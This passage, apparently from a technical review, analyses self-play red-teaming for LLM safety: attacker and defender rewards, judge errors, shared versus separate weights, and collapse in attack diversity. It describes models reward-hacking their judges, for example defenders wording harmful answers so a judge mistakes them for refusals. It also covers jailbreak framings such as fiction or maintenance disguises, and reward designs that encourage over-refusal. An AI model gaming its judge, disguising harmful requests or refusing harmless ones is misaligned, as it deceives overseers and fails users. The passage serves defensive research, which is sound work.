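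$\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over a role's tokens. $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the frozen copy of the network that generated the batch, so $\rho_{P,t}$ measures how much a token's probability has changed since then. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 12% does not increase the objective any further. The limit matters because each batch is used for several small updates, which could otherwise change the network a lot based on text that an older version generated.

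Each update uses a mixture of attacks and responses, so it changes both roles at once. The algorithm then freezes a new copy of the network and starts the next round with fresh seeds. The defender therefore faces an attacker that has learned from the previous round. Training stops after 200 steps.

### Supervised training on the model's own answers

Training on these rewards alone can make the model worse at ordinary conversation. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model prefers a system's answers to those of a strong reference model. Qwen2.5-14B won 36.9% of these comparisons before self-play and 21.0% afterwards. Liu and colleagues therefore optionally add a second loss,

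$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

which makes the network more likely to reproduce a given answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The 30,000 prompts are all ordinary or harmless ones, half from WildJailbreak and half from HelpSteer3, a general dataset for training assistants. The starting model answers each prompt, then writes out in a separate session the reasoning that might have led to its answer. Classifiers remove harmful answers and mistaken refusals, which make up less than 3% of the total.

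With this addition, the win rate recovered to 38.1%, but the model became somewhat less robust. Attack success on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts rose from 5.4% to 8.0%, still well below the original model's 16.9%. Most of the lost conversational quality seems to come from training the model to use the reasoning format, and self-play was probably not the main cause. The win rate fell to 22.5% for a model that Liu and colleagues trained only as a defender with the same reasoning format, but stayed at 37.7% for one trained by self-play without hidden reasoning.

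### Training time

Liu and colleagues report that self-play takes 44–48% more time than training only the defender on fixed prompts. On four Nvidia H200 processors, training Llama-3.1-8B took 2 hours 43 minutes with self-play and 1 hour 51 minutes without. The extra time roughly matches the 50% increase in samples to generate and learn from. For every two seeds, the defender writes two responses in either case, but in self-play the attacker also writes one new prompt.

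At this scale, time and memory requirements are not a serious argument against self-play. Both methods need the same amount of memory because the attacker and defender share their weights. Including the supervised training time for both methods reduces the relative difference in training time. The total times for Llama were then almost equal, at about three and a half hours, while Qwen2.5-7B still took 15% longer with self-play.

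### When the judge is wrong

The reward table assumes that every label is correct. If the judge mislabels an exchange, the reward can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the attacker has disguised the file-deletion request, and keep both terms at size 1. The defender's rewards are then:

| Judge's mistake | Defender refuses | Defender complies |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 |
| Labels the prompt harmless | 0 | 0 |
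| Labels the harmful response harmless | +2 | 0 |
| Makes both mistakes | 0 | +2 |

If the classifier mislabels only the prompt, training gives the defender no incentive to refuse. If it mislabels only the response, refusing is still better than complying, but by a smaller margin. If it mislabels both, training teaches the defender to comply. The two mistakes may often occur together, because the same classifier labels both, and a disguise that makes a request look like maintenance may do the same for the answer.

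The attacker loses the revision term if it disguises a harmful seed so well that the judge labels it harmless, and its instructions also say that the classifier should still detect the harm. These measures keep many misleading exchanges out of training, but they also limit what the defender can learn. The attacker has little incentive to look for disguises that the judge would miss, even though a real attacker would use them.

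Either player can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A defender might learn to word harmful instructions so that the judge mistakes them for a refusal. An attacker might find prompts that lead the judge to label ordinary responses harmful. The players' opposed goals don't correct this, because the attacker earns no reward when the judge misses a harmful response.

An attacker can also change the subject. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes attackers that earn high rewards from responses that the judge scores as unsafe but that have little to do with the seed. Given the file-deletion seed, such an attacker might get the defender to write insults instead. The remedy there is a gate:

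$$R_A = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{sim}(a, s) > \tau\big] \cdot R_{\text{judge}}$$

$R_{\text{judge}}$ is 0 for a safe response, ½ for a controversial one and 1 for an unsafe one. The first factor is 1 if the similarity between the attack $a$ and the seed $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise, so an attack on a different subject gets a reward of 0. Self-RedTeam's revision term is looser because it compares only the harm labels, so an attack that switched from deleting files to writing insults would keep the "harmful" label and the bonus.

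In mathematics, researchers can measure how badly training against a judge can go by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to solve school maths problems, using rewards from a language-model judge that did not have the correct answers. The share of solutions that the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the reward was instead an exact match with the correct answer, the judge's approval rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by three percentage points. The inflation in approval was weaker with a stricter judge, which initially approved 13% of wrong solutions rather than 65%. A specialized safety classifier may well be harder to fool than these judges, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but they show that reward can rise substantially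 without any improvement in accuracy.

### Do the gains depend on WildGuard?

Researchers can't check safety against a correct answer, as they can with a maths problem, so they have to test for this kind of reward hacking by changing the judge. Liu and colleagues offer three checks.

The best of these is retraining Qwen2.5-7B with a judge from another family, Qwen3Guard, but still evaluating it with WildGuard. The retrained model beat the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 measures. For instance, attack success on the adversarial prompts of WildGuardTest was 15.6%, compared with 17.9% after training with WildGuard and 30.3% before any self-play. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's particular mistakes, training without WildGuard should have produced worse scores. The result doesn't rule out mistakes that the two classifiers share.

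Liu and colleagues also tested models against attacks that adapt to the defender. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged one attack method, and a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark judged two others. Attack success fell for every method and model they tested. This is also good evidence, since neither judge had supplied a training reward.

The third check, on benchmarks with predefined labels, is much weaker. Liu and colleagues argue that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench do not depend on a classifier's judgment. The labels establish which prompts are harmful, but the evaluation still uses a harmfulness or refusal classifier to decide whether the model complied. The benchmarks therefore remove only one of the three possible sources of error. Liu and colleagues also report that self-play did not improve every result. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1%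 to 95.8%.

Paulus and colleagues independently tested the released Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-4o to judge whether responses were harmful rather than whether they were refusals. Attack success fell substantially on three benchmarks, including from 31.6% to 16.8% on HarmBench. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character, attack success was 36.3% both before and after training, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Most of the robustness therefore seems to be real, but the gain on DAN depends on how one judges the responses. All these judges are models, so any error they share would go unnoticed.

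### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

In their AdvGame system, Paulus and colleagues try to make the judge's task easier by having it compare two responses. For each seed, an attacker with its own weights writes two prompts. The judge checks whether each prompt preserves the seed's meaning, and the defender writes two responses to each one that passes. The judge then picks the response that better steers away from the request if the seed is harmful, or the more helpful response if it is harmless.

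The comparison updates the defender through direct preference optimization, which needs no numerical reward. For an attack prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]}\Big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbols $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ have the same meaning as before, applied to whole responses, so $d(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of response $y$. The value of $\beta$ is now 0.1. The loss falls as the defender becomes more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one, relative to the starting model.

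To update the attacker, the judge takes the defender's better response to each prompt and compares the two. It now swaps its two standards, ranking compliance higher for harmful seeds and avoidance higher for harmless ones. This gives the non-zero-sum reward described earlier. A prompt that changes the seed's meaning always ranks below one that preserves it.

Paulus and colleagues tested several parts of the design on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are attack success rates, in percent.

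| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to win | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge sees one response at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

In the version with separate judging, the judge scores each response alone and the higher score wins. In the full version, the judge is also told to score each response from 0 to 10, but it reads both responses together, which presumably helps it apply the same standard to them. This change alone cut attack success on HarmBench from 14.1% to 4.7%.

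The rewards during training showed the opposite pattern, so a developer who used them to choose a judge would have picked the wrong one. Rewards were higher with separate judging, and higher with a 7-billion-parameter judge than with a 32-billion-parameter one. Paulus and colleagues interpret both results as signs of reward hacking.

On these benchmarks, training the attacker to win mattered less than the judge did. When the attacker learned only to write in the correct format, the defender still became almost as robust on HarmBench and considerably more robust than before on the others. A fixed dataset might not have done as well, because even this attacker keeps writing new prompts. The largest effect came from generating attacks and responses with a running average of recent weights instead of the latest ones, which AdvGame does for stability.

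Paulus and colleagues did not test the non-zero-sum reward on its own, so its contribution is unknown. The pairwise judge is not always better. With an algorithm that learns from numerical rewards, it improved safety but made the model less useful. AdvGame also worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B, where compliance with harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks dropped from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this drop to a weaker attacker that covered fewer prompts of this kind.

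On the shared tests with Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame was far more robust than Self-RedTeam, with 4.7% attack success on HarmBench against 16.8%. But it used separate weights, a larger judge and much more computation. Its training runs were allowed 16 H200 processors for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam's used four H200s for two to four hours. The difference between the systems is therefore weak evidence of the reward's own effect, and the tests within AdvGame are better evidence.

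### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge may also become less accurate as training goes on, because the attacker keeps producing prompts unlike those the judge learned from. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a judge alongside the two players. All three start from the same Qwen3 model but have separate weights. Each training cycle updates the attacker, then the defender, then the judge.

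The judge trains on exchanges between the attacker and the defender, and between the attacker and several other models. A group of safety models labels each response as safe or unsafe, and further models label the safe ones as plain refusals or useful guidance. The judge learns to predict the majority label. It therefore trains on recent attacks, but its standard of harm still comes from the labeling models, so it can learn any mistakes that most of them make.

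The defender receives −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for safe guidance. Since Tan and colleagues start from harmful requests only, the extra point for guidance is what keeps the defender from refusing everything. The three systems thus give quite different incentives for responding to the same harmful request:

| Response to a harmful request | Self-RedTeam (both terms 1) | TriPlay-RL | AdvGame's judge, for comparing responses |
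|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | −2 | −1 | 0–2 |
| Plain refusal | +2 | 0 | 3–5 |
| Safe guidance without a refusal | 0 | +1 | 8–10 |

Self-RedTeam's reward favours a plain refusal, if the classifier does not also count safe guidance as a refusal. TriPlay-RL and AdvGame favour safe guidance, which is more helpful than a refusal to someone with a legitimate purpose. But guidance is harder for the judge to assess, because it becomes a harmful answer if it is slightly too specific.

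Tan and colleagues report that attack success against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on the benchmark JailBreakBench, with little change in general reasoning. They did not test whether the defender refuses harmless requests, so it remains unclear whether the reward for guidance prevents over-refusal.

The judges improved too. On 3,000 test examples, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 97.0% to 98.2% for the largest. The smallest judge was still wrong on about 44% of the examples, and the test set may be easier than the exchanges in training because it includes only examples on which two labelling methods agreed.

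It is hard to tell how much the judge's improvement contributed. Tan and colleagues did not train a defender with a frozen judge for comparison, and the largest judge was so accurate at the start that it had little room to improve. They warn that this kind of closed loop may amplify the judge's errors from one iteration to the next. A defender that learns from a mistaken verdict produces more responses of the same kind, and if the voting models make the same mistake, the judge's next round of training will reinforce it.

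## One network in both roles, or two

Self-RedTeam uses the rewards from both roles to update the same weights, so each update trains one network both to attack itself and to resist those attacks. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these aims interfere with each other and leave the defender facing a weak attacker. Their system and *MAGIC* therefore give each role separate weights. There is fairly good evidence that separate weights produce stronger attackers, but the evidence for more robust defenders is much more mixed.

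### Reasons to use one network

The main practical reason to use one network is memory. Two full models need about twice as much, unless developers keep moving weights on and off the GPUs, and Liu and colleagues wanted researchers with limited hardware to be able to use their method. A single model is also simpler to run. When the team switched from Llama to Qwen models, they did not have to change the learning rate, the batch size or the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

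Using one network in both roles tests how far a model can improve by finding its own weaknesses. A defender trained against a separate attacker may overfit to that attacker's usual strategies. A single network could also apply what it learns in one role to the other. For example, learning to disguise a request as routine maintenance might help it recognize the same disguise when defending.

### The gradient argument

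The argument against sharing concerns gradients. A role's gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that the role's average reward rises fastest. With the simple zero-sum score $r(y_A, y_D)$ from Theorem 1, the gradients for the defender and the attacker are

$$g_D = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)\big], \qquad g_A = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big]$$

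Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction that makes the network more likely to write the text $y$. In shared-weight self-play, the network moves along the sum of the two:

$$g_D + g_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_A,y_D)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

La Malfa and colleagues consider two cases of this formula. If the defender resists the attack and $r$ is positive, the first term makes the safe response more likely and the second makes the attack prompt less likely, so the network learns not to generate prompts it can already handle. If the attack succeeds and $r$ is negative, the first term makes the response that let the attack succeed less likely, and the second makes the attack prompt more likely.

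They then consider an update for the defender alone, with step size $\eta$. If $J_A$ and $J_D$ are the two roles' average rewards, the attacker's reward after the update is

$$J_A(\theta + \eta \nabla_\theta J_D) = J_A(\theta) + \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta J_A, \nabla_\theta J_D\rangle + O(\eta^2)$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions point broadly the same way and negative when they point in broadly opposite ways. A step meant for the defender therefore also affects the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues predict that the network will settle into "self-consistency", in which its attacks and defences are matched to each other but neither becomes strong by outside standards.

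The derivation does not establish this. In a zero-sum game $J_A = -J_D$, so anything that raises the defender's reward lowers the attacker's by the same amount, even if the two share no weights. The two cases also describe ordinary learning, since an attacker with its own weights would also drop prompts that fail and repeat those that work. Sharing weights matters only if learning to write different prompts also changes how the network responds to prompts.

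To isolate that effect, one can calculate how much each role's own behaviour improves when the network takes the combined step $\eta(g_D + g_A)$. To first order,

$$\text{gain from better responses} = \eta\big(\|g_D\|^2 + \langle g_A, g_D\rangle\big), \qquad \text{gain from better attacks} = \eta\big(\|g_A\|^2 + \langle g_A, g_D\rangle\big)$$

With separate weights, the inner product disappears from both expressions. If the gradients have equal length and a cosine similarity of −0.3, sharing weights slows both roles to 70% of the speed they would have with separate weights. At +0.3, sharing speeds both up to 130%, the kind of benefit expected under the shared-skill argument. The sign has to be measured, because the derivation doesn't determine it.

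Reward curves can't show whether sharing one network helps both players or slows both. To first order, the defender's average score changes by the difference between the two players' gains, $\eta(\|g_D\|^2 - \|g_A\|^2)$. The effect of sharing is the inner product of $g_D$ and $g_A$, which adds equally to both gains and so cancels in the difference.

### How far the roles collide

The formulas above leave out the instructions. The network writes an attack after reading a seed prompt and an instruction to disguise it, and it writes a response after reading the attack and an instruction to act as an assistant. La Malfa and colleagues say in a footnote that they omit this conditioning "without loss of generality", but it could determine whether the two roles conflict. A network that could set its behaviour separately for each instruction would have an inner product of zero and no conflict. Real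 networks reuse much of the same machinery for both tasks, so some interference is likely, but how much has to be measured.

The role-specific normalization in Self-RedTeam keeps one role from dominating the other, but it does not remove conflicts between their gradients. Subtracting a role's average reward leaves the expected direction of its gradient unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only the gradient's length, so two gradients that pointed in opposite directions before normalization still do afterwards.

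The attacker's refusals are some evidence that the two roles interfere with each other. In a sample of 4,527 attempts to write attacks, the Llama-3.1-8B network refused 25% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that its safety training carries over into the attacker role through the shared weights. Sharing can't be the whole explanation, because *MAGIC* reports that the ordinary Llama model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests before any self-play. The three Qwen models refused at most 0.11% of the time, so a single network can learn to refuse in one role and attack in the other.

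A Llama variant whose refusal behaviour had been removed before self-play provides clearer evidence. After self-play, it refused 7% of the time as an attacker. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement on 25%, but the variant initially complied with nearly everything. Training the defender therefore probably caused most of these refusals, as expected from the gradient argument.

In *Reflections and Fragments*, which has authors from both groups, self-play strengthened both the attacker and the defender on three newer models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each role had its own small set of trainable weights, which avoided any conflict between the roles, so the results don't measure how much performance a shared network would have lost to that conflict.

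### Separate adapters on a frozen model

That design comes from La Malfa and colleagues' Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. It relies on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to train a large model. Suppose $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Training leaves $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

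The rank $r$ is small. If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank is 32, the adapter has about 262,000 trainable parameters, while $W$ has 16.8 million parameters.

The attacker and the defender each get an adapter for the same frozen model. In each round, the model first runs with the attacker's adapter and rewrites the seed prompt. It then runs with the defender's adapter and responds. WildGuard judges the exchange as in Self-RedTeam, and each role's reward changes only that role's adapter, so training one role no longer changes the other's weights. The two still influence each other because the defender learns from the attacker's prompts.

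La Malfa and colleagues put adapters on all the main matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-32 adapter adds about 250 million parameters, or 1.8%. Using adapters takes much less memory than using two full models, but it does not obviously save time. A 100-step run at this size took about five hours on three H200 processors, whereas Liu and colleagues' 200-step runs took two to four hours on four.

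Training can also collapse. With rank-32 adapters, the 7-billion-parameter defender was doing reasonably well after 50 steps, with 21.7% attack success on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts. After 100 steps, attack success was 80.7% on those prompts, 100% on DAN and 98.4% on HarmBench, and the model complied with only 3% of harmless XSTest prompts. Collapsed models typically write strings of exclamation marks, which are of little use to an attacker, so the high attack success rates probably reflect how the evaluation scores nonsense. Training with rank 16 worked at this model size. Liu and colleagues consider adapter-based methods more brittle than training all the weights, and the collapse at rank 32 supports their view.

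### Are the separate attackers stronger?

To test the attackers, La Malfa and colleagues had each one rewrite 100 harmful requests, then sent the rewritten requests to the original Qwen2.5 model of the same size. GPT-5.4 judged the responses, counting an attack as successful only if the response gave substantive harmful help. They also held a tournament in which each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. The table shows attack success rates.

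| Attacker | Target | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared weights | Defender with separate adapter | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapter | Defender with shared weights | 17% | 18% |

With 100 prompts per test, a gap between two of these rates has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 12 percentage points. The gaps range from 11 to 17 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain them. But each rate comes from one trained attacker, and testing more prompts would not show how much the results vary between training runs. La Malfa and colleagues also give no rate for an untrained attacker on these prompts, so it is unclear whether shared-weight training improved the attacker only a little or made it worse.

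The gap seems to have different causes at different model sizes. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the attacks, and it found that the 3B shared-weight attacker often commented on making the prompt more detailed instead of writing the prompt. Learning two roles at once may be hard for a small network, but that is a different problem from an attacker that has stopped searching for stronger attacks. The 7B shared-weight attacker usually wrote coherent prompts, but they were often short and thinly disguised, which fits the predicted self-consistency better.

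The tournament is less informative about defenders. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight defender is "markedly more permissive", but the two defenders faced different attackers, and the attackers with adapters were already much more successful against the original model. Compared with the original 3B model, the shared-weight defender cut the adapter attacker's success rate by about half, from 35% to 17%, and the adapter defender cut the shared-weight attacker's by about two thirds, from 18% to 6%. At 7B the cuts were a quarter and a third, but the cut of a third is a difference of three prompts. Most of the gap in the tournament therefore seems to come from the attackers. A fairer test would send the same attacks to both defenders.

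### Are the defenders more robust?

On the standard benchmarks, both defenders do get the same prompts, and many more of them. The first four columns of results show attack success rates (lower is better), and the last shows compliance with harmless XSTest prompts (higher is better). All figures are percentages from La Malfa and colleagues' own tests.

| Size | Version | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered |
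|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original | 28.2 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 96.0 |
| 3B | Shared weights | 23.4 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 | 93.2 |
| 3B | Separate adapters | 12.2 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 95.2 |
| 7B | Original | 27.9 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 91.2 |
| 7B | Shared weights | 17.8 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 | 88.8 |
| 7B | Separate adapters | 16.9 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 88.4 |
| 14B | Original | 14.6 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 | 98.4 |
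| 14B | Shared weights | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 | 96.8 |
| 14B | Separate adapters | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 | 96.8 |

At 3B, the adapters do much better than the shared-weight defender. The methods are about equal at 7B, and at 14B the shared-weight defender does better on three of the four attack benchmarks. One explanation is that a larger network has more capacity to represent the two roles separately, so sharing weights reduces its performance less. But three sizes of one model family, with one shared-weight model at each size, are not enough to establish a trend.

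Even the 3B result depends on the adapter's settings. With rank 16 and the same number of steps, attack success on WildJailbreak was 86.7%, barely better than the 88.5% for shared weights. La Malfa and colleagues report several ranks and checkpoints for each model size and feature a different combination for each size, so the adapters had more chances to do well than the single shared-weight model.

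Training with adapters both separates the roles and freezes the original weights, so the comparison also changes two things at once. Freezing alone could explain why the 3B adapter model's average score on reasoning tests fell only from 74.5% to 73.8%, while the shared-weight model's fell to 67.1%. The natural control is a single adapter shared by both roles and trained with the same rank, rewards and number of steps. La Malfa and colleagues did not run it, so their results can't isolate the effect of gradient conflict.

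The baseline's results also differ between papers. Liu and colleagues reported that Self-RedTeam cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 86.4% to 48.9% at 7B, but La Malfa and colleagues measured a drop from 89.7% to only 72.6%. The reason is unclear, since the two groups report similar scores for the original model and for the trained model on WildGuardTest. Their WildJailbreak scores for the trained model differ by 24 points, far more than the three-point gap between shared weights and adapters at 7B.

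### Two full models, updated in turn

*MAGIC* uses more hardware and separates the players completely. Each has a full set of weights and four GPUs. Because an ordinary safety-trained model tends to refuse the attacker's job, training starts with a warm-up for the attacker:

1. The harmful examples for the warm-up come from SorryBench, a collection of 440 harmful requests with 20 disguised versions of each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out reasoning that could lead from the plain request to the disguised one. Another 20,000 examples start from harmless requests. The attacker learns to imitate these examples through supervised training.
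2. The attacker is then frozen for 15 steps while the defender learns. For each seed, the attacker writes one prompt and the defender writes four responses. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average of the four, so the defender isn't penalized simply for getting a hard prompt.
3. For the next 15 steps the defender is frozen and the attacker learns. It writes four versions of each seed, the defender answers each one, and GRPO compares the four results.
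4. The two phases alternate until step 200. The 30,000 seeds are half harmful and half harmless.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* has a similar schedule but a different warm-up. Its attacker is trained with reinforcement learning against a frozen defender, first in single-message attacks and then over several turns, before the two models begin alternating training. Wallace and colleagues also keep the roles separate at production scale.

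*MAGIC*'s rewards resemble Self-RedTeam's, with a harm term of 1 and a refusal term of 0.5, but the refusal term depends on the seed's label, not on the prompt the attacker wrote. *MAGIC* also doesn't reward the attacker for preserving the seed's meaning. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, the defender earns 1.5 for refusing it and only 0.5 for answering it properly, so the reward encourages over-refusal. The attacker loses only 0.5 if the defender answers, compared with 1.5 for a faithful attack that the defender refuses. This gives the attacker a reason to drift off topic, although its instructions tell it not to. In practice, compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 93.6% to 88.8% at 14B and hardly changed at 7B.

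*MAGIC*'s defenders resisted attacks better than Self-RedTeam's. On WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts, attack success against the 7B model was 36.5% before training, 25.5% after training with Self-RedTeam and 2.3% with *MAGIC*. However, Qwen3Guard judged this test and had also supplied *MAGIC*'s training rewards. The choice of judge makes a large difference. On 320 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, attack success with Qwen3Guard as judge was 25.0% for the original model, 4.7% for Self-RedTeam and 1.9% for *MAGIC*. With GPT-4o as judge, the rates were 25.6%, 19.4% and 13.4%. *MAGIC* did best under both judges, but under GPT-4o it prevented only about half of the original model's failures.

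We can't attribute *MAGIC*'s lead to separate weights alone, because the method also uses the attacker warm-up, a different judge and learning algorithm, and twice as many GPUs. Its ablations vary the attacker's training, but none has the two roles share weights.

*MAGIC*'s attacker became stronger against models other than its own defender. On 600 harmful requests, with one rewrite each and GPT-4o as judge, it succeeded 58.0% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. It also did better against models it had not trained with, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, where its success rate was 31.3%, up from 24.7%. Against *MAGIC*'s own defender it succeeded only 9.0% of the time, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5%. The attacker had trained in both the warm-up and the game, so these figures do not show how much of its strength came from playing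 against a defender.

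## Keeping the attacker's attacks varied

An attacker can raise its success rate by finding one disguise that usually works and using it for every request. The defender then practises on a narrower range of attacks. This narrowing, known as diversity collapse, undermines the main argument for using an adaptive opponent instead of a fixed dataset.

### Why attackers settle on one tactic

In reinforcement learning, an attacker normally earns reward for each success but not for variety. Suppose it has two ways to disguise the file-deletion request. Presenting the request as part of a novel works 60% of the time, and presenting it as routine maintenance works 50% of the time. The defender would benefit from practising on both, but the attacker earns the most reward by presenting the request as fiction every time.

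The penalty for drifting from the starting model pulls the other way, but usually not by much. If a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0 and each tactic counts as a single action, the formula for AdvGame's best defender, with penalty weight $\beta$, also applies to the attacker:

$$\frac{\pi_A(\text{novel})}{\pi_A(\text{maintenance})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{novel})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{maintenance})}\; e^{(0.6-0.5)/\beta}$$

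Self-RedTeam uses $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the last factor about 22,000. A run of a few hundred steps won't reach that value, but it will move toward it. The process also reinforces itself, because the attacker can improve only the tactics it tries.

A defender that sees only requests framed as fiction can succeed by learning just the signs of fiction, which won't help with the maintenance disguise. Once it refuses every such request, its rewards stop varying and it stops learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, from Microsoft, describes a co-training system called AdvGRPO. The researchers select the defender checkpoint from about the point where the attacker's reward levels off. They warn that further training risks overfitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies.

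A defender that learns should counteract some of this. As it gets used to novel attacks, their success rate falls below 50% and maintenance becomes the better choice. However, the attacker may then switch entirely from one tactic to the other and never use a mixture.

### Three ways to measure variety

Word overlap is the simplest measure of variety. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each attack shares with the others, and a lower score means more variety. It doesn't detect repeated ideas, so two requests framed as thrillers count as different if their wording differs.

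Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close attacks are in meaning. A network turns each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and researchers average the similarity over all pairs. The measure is sensitive to subject matter, so a thriller about identity theft and a thriller about fake news may get a low similarity score even though they use the same tactic. Comparing only attacks that started from the same seed reduces this problem.

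For a tactic count, a language model assigns each attack to one tactic on a fixed list. If $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$, the entropy $H$ and the effective number of tactics $N$ are

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad N = 2^H$$

Four equally common tactics give $N = 4$. If one tactic accounts for 97% of attacks and three others for 1% each, $N$ is only about 1.2. This measure comes closest to what matters for the defender, but it depends on the list of tactics and on the model that assigns the labels. It misses any tactic that isn't on the list, and an attack that combines two tactics gets only one label.

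### Self-RedTeam's attackers

Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another by self-play. GPT-4o then sorted about 250 attacks from the end of each run into 35 known jailbreak tactics. Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks embedded the request in a detailed narrative, and the effective number of tactics was 1.9. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks, and the effective number was 4.6. For harmless seeds only, the difference in effective number was smaller, with about 4.9 under self-play and 3.3 against the fixed defender.

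This is good evidence that an opponent that keeps changing can stop an attacker from settling on a single tactic, but weaker evidence that the attacks cover a broad range of tactics. Five tactics made up 99% of the self-play attacks, so the other 30 on the list hardly appeared. Apart from narratives, the two most common were toning down the wording of the request and implying the harm without stating it, which may not be very different.

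Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, measured by embedding similarity, than those of an attacker with a fixed defender. Part of this gap probably arose because that attacker kept returning to a few subjects, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever the seed. Self-play's attacks were only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model's, so self-play seems mostly to have preserved variety that the model already had.

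Liu and colleagues also argue that self-play discovers novel attacks, because the original model assigns them lower probability. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, was 24.74 for the self-play attacks and 8.62 for the comparison attacks. According to the main text, the comparison attacks came from an attacker trained against a fixed defender, but according to the appendix, they came from the untrained model. A model's own writing generally has low perplexity under that model, so the increase shows that training changed the attacks, but not that the attacker found new tactics.

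### AdvGRPO and two remedies that did not work

*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that AdvGRPO's attackers collapse onto a narrow set of framings, including during co-training. However, its controlled measurements come from attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, so the two papers agree about frozen opponents.

The Microsoft team tried two remedies that act on token entropy, the unpredictability of the attacker's next token. The first adds a bonus to the training objective whenever average entropy falls below a threshold. The bonus applies only to the first five tokens, where the attacker is likely to commit to a tactic, and it grows when attacks are failing. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy, then rescales the updates so the two effects cancel.

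Three 14-billion-parameter attackers, each trained for 200 steps, differed only in their entropy method. Each generated eight attacks for every test request.

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Word overlap (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
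| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

With no remedy or with OPEFO, the attacker nearly always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. The bonus added documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but these are still harmless-looking fictional or professional settings. The bonus also lowered attack success by ten percentage points and was hard to tune, since raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker's text incoherent.

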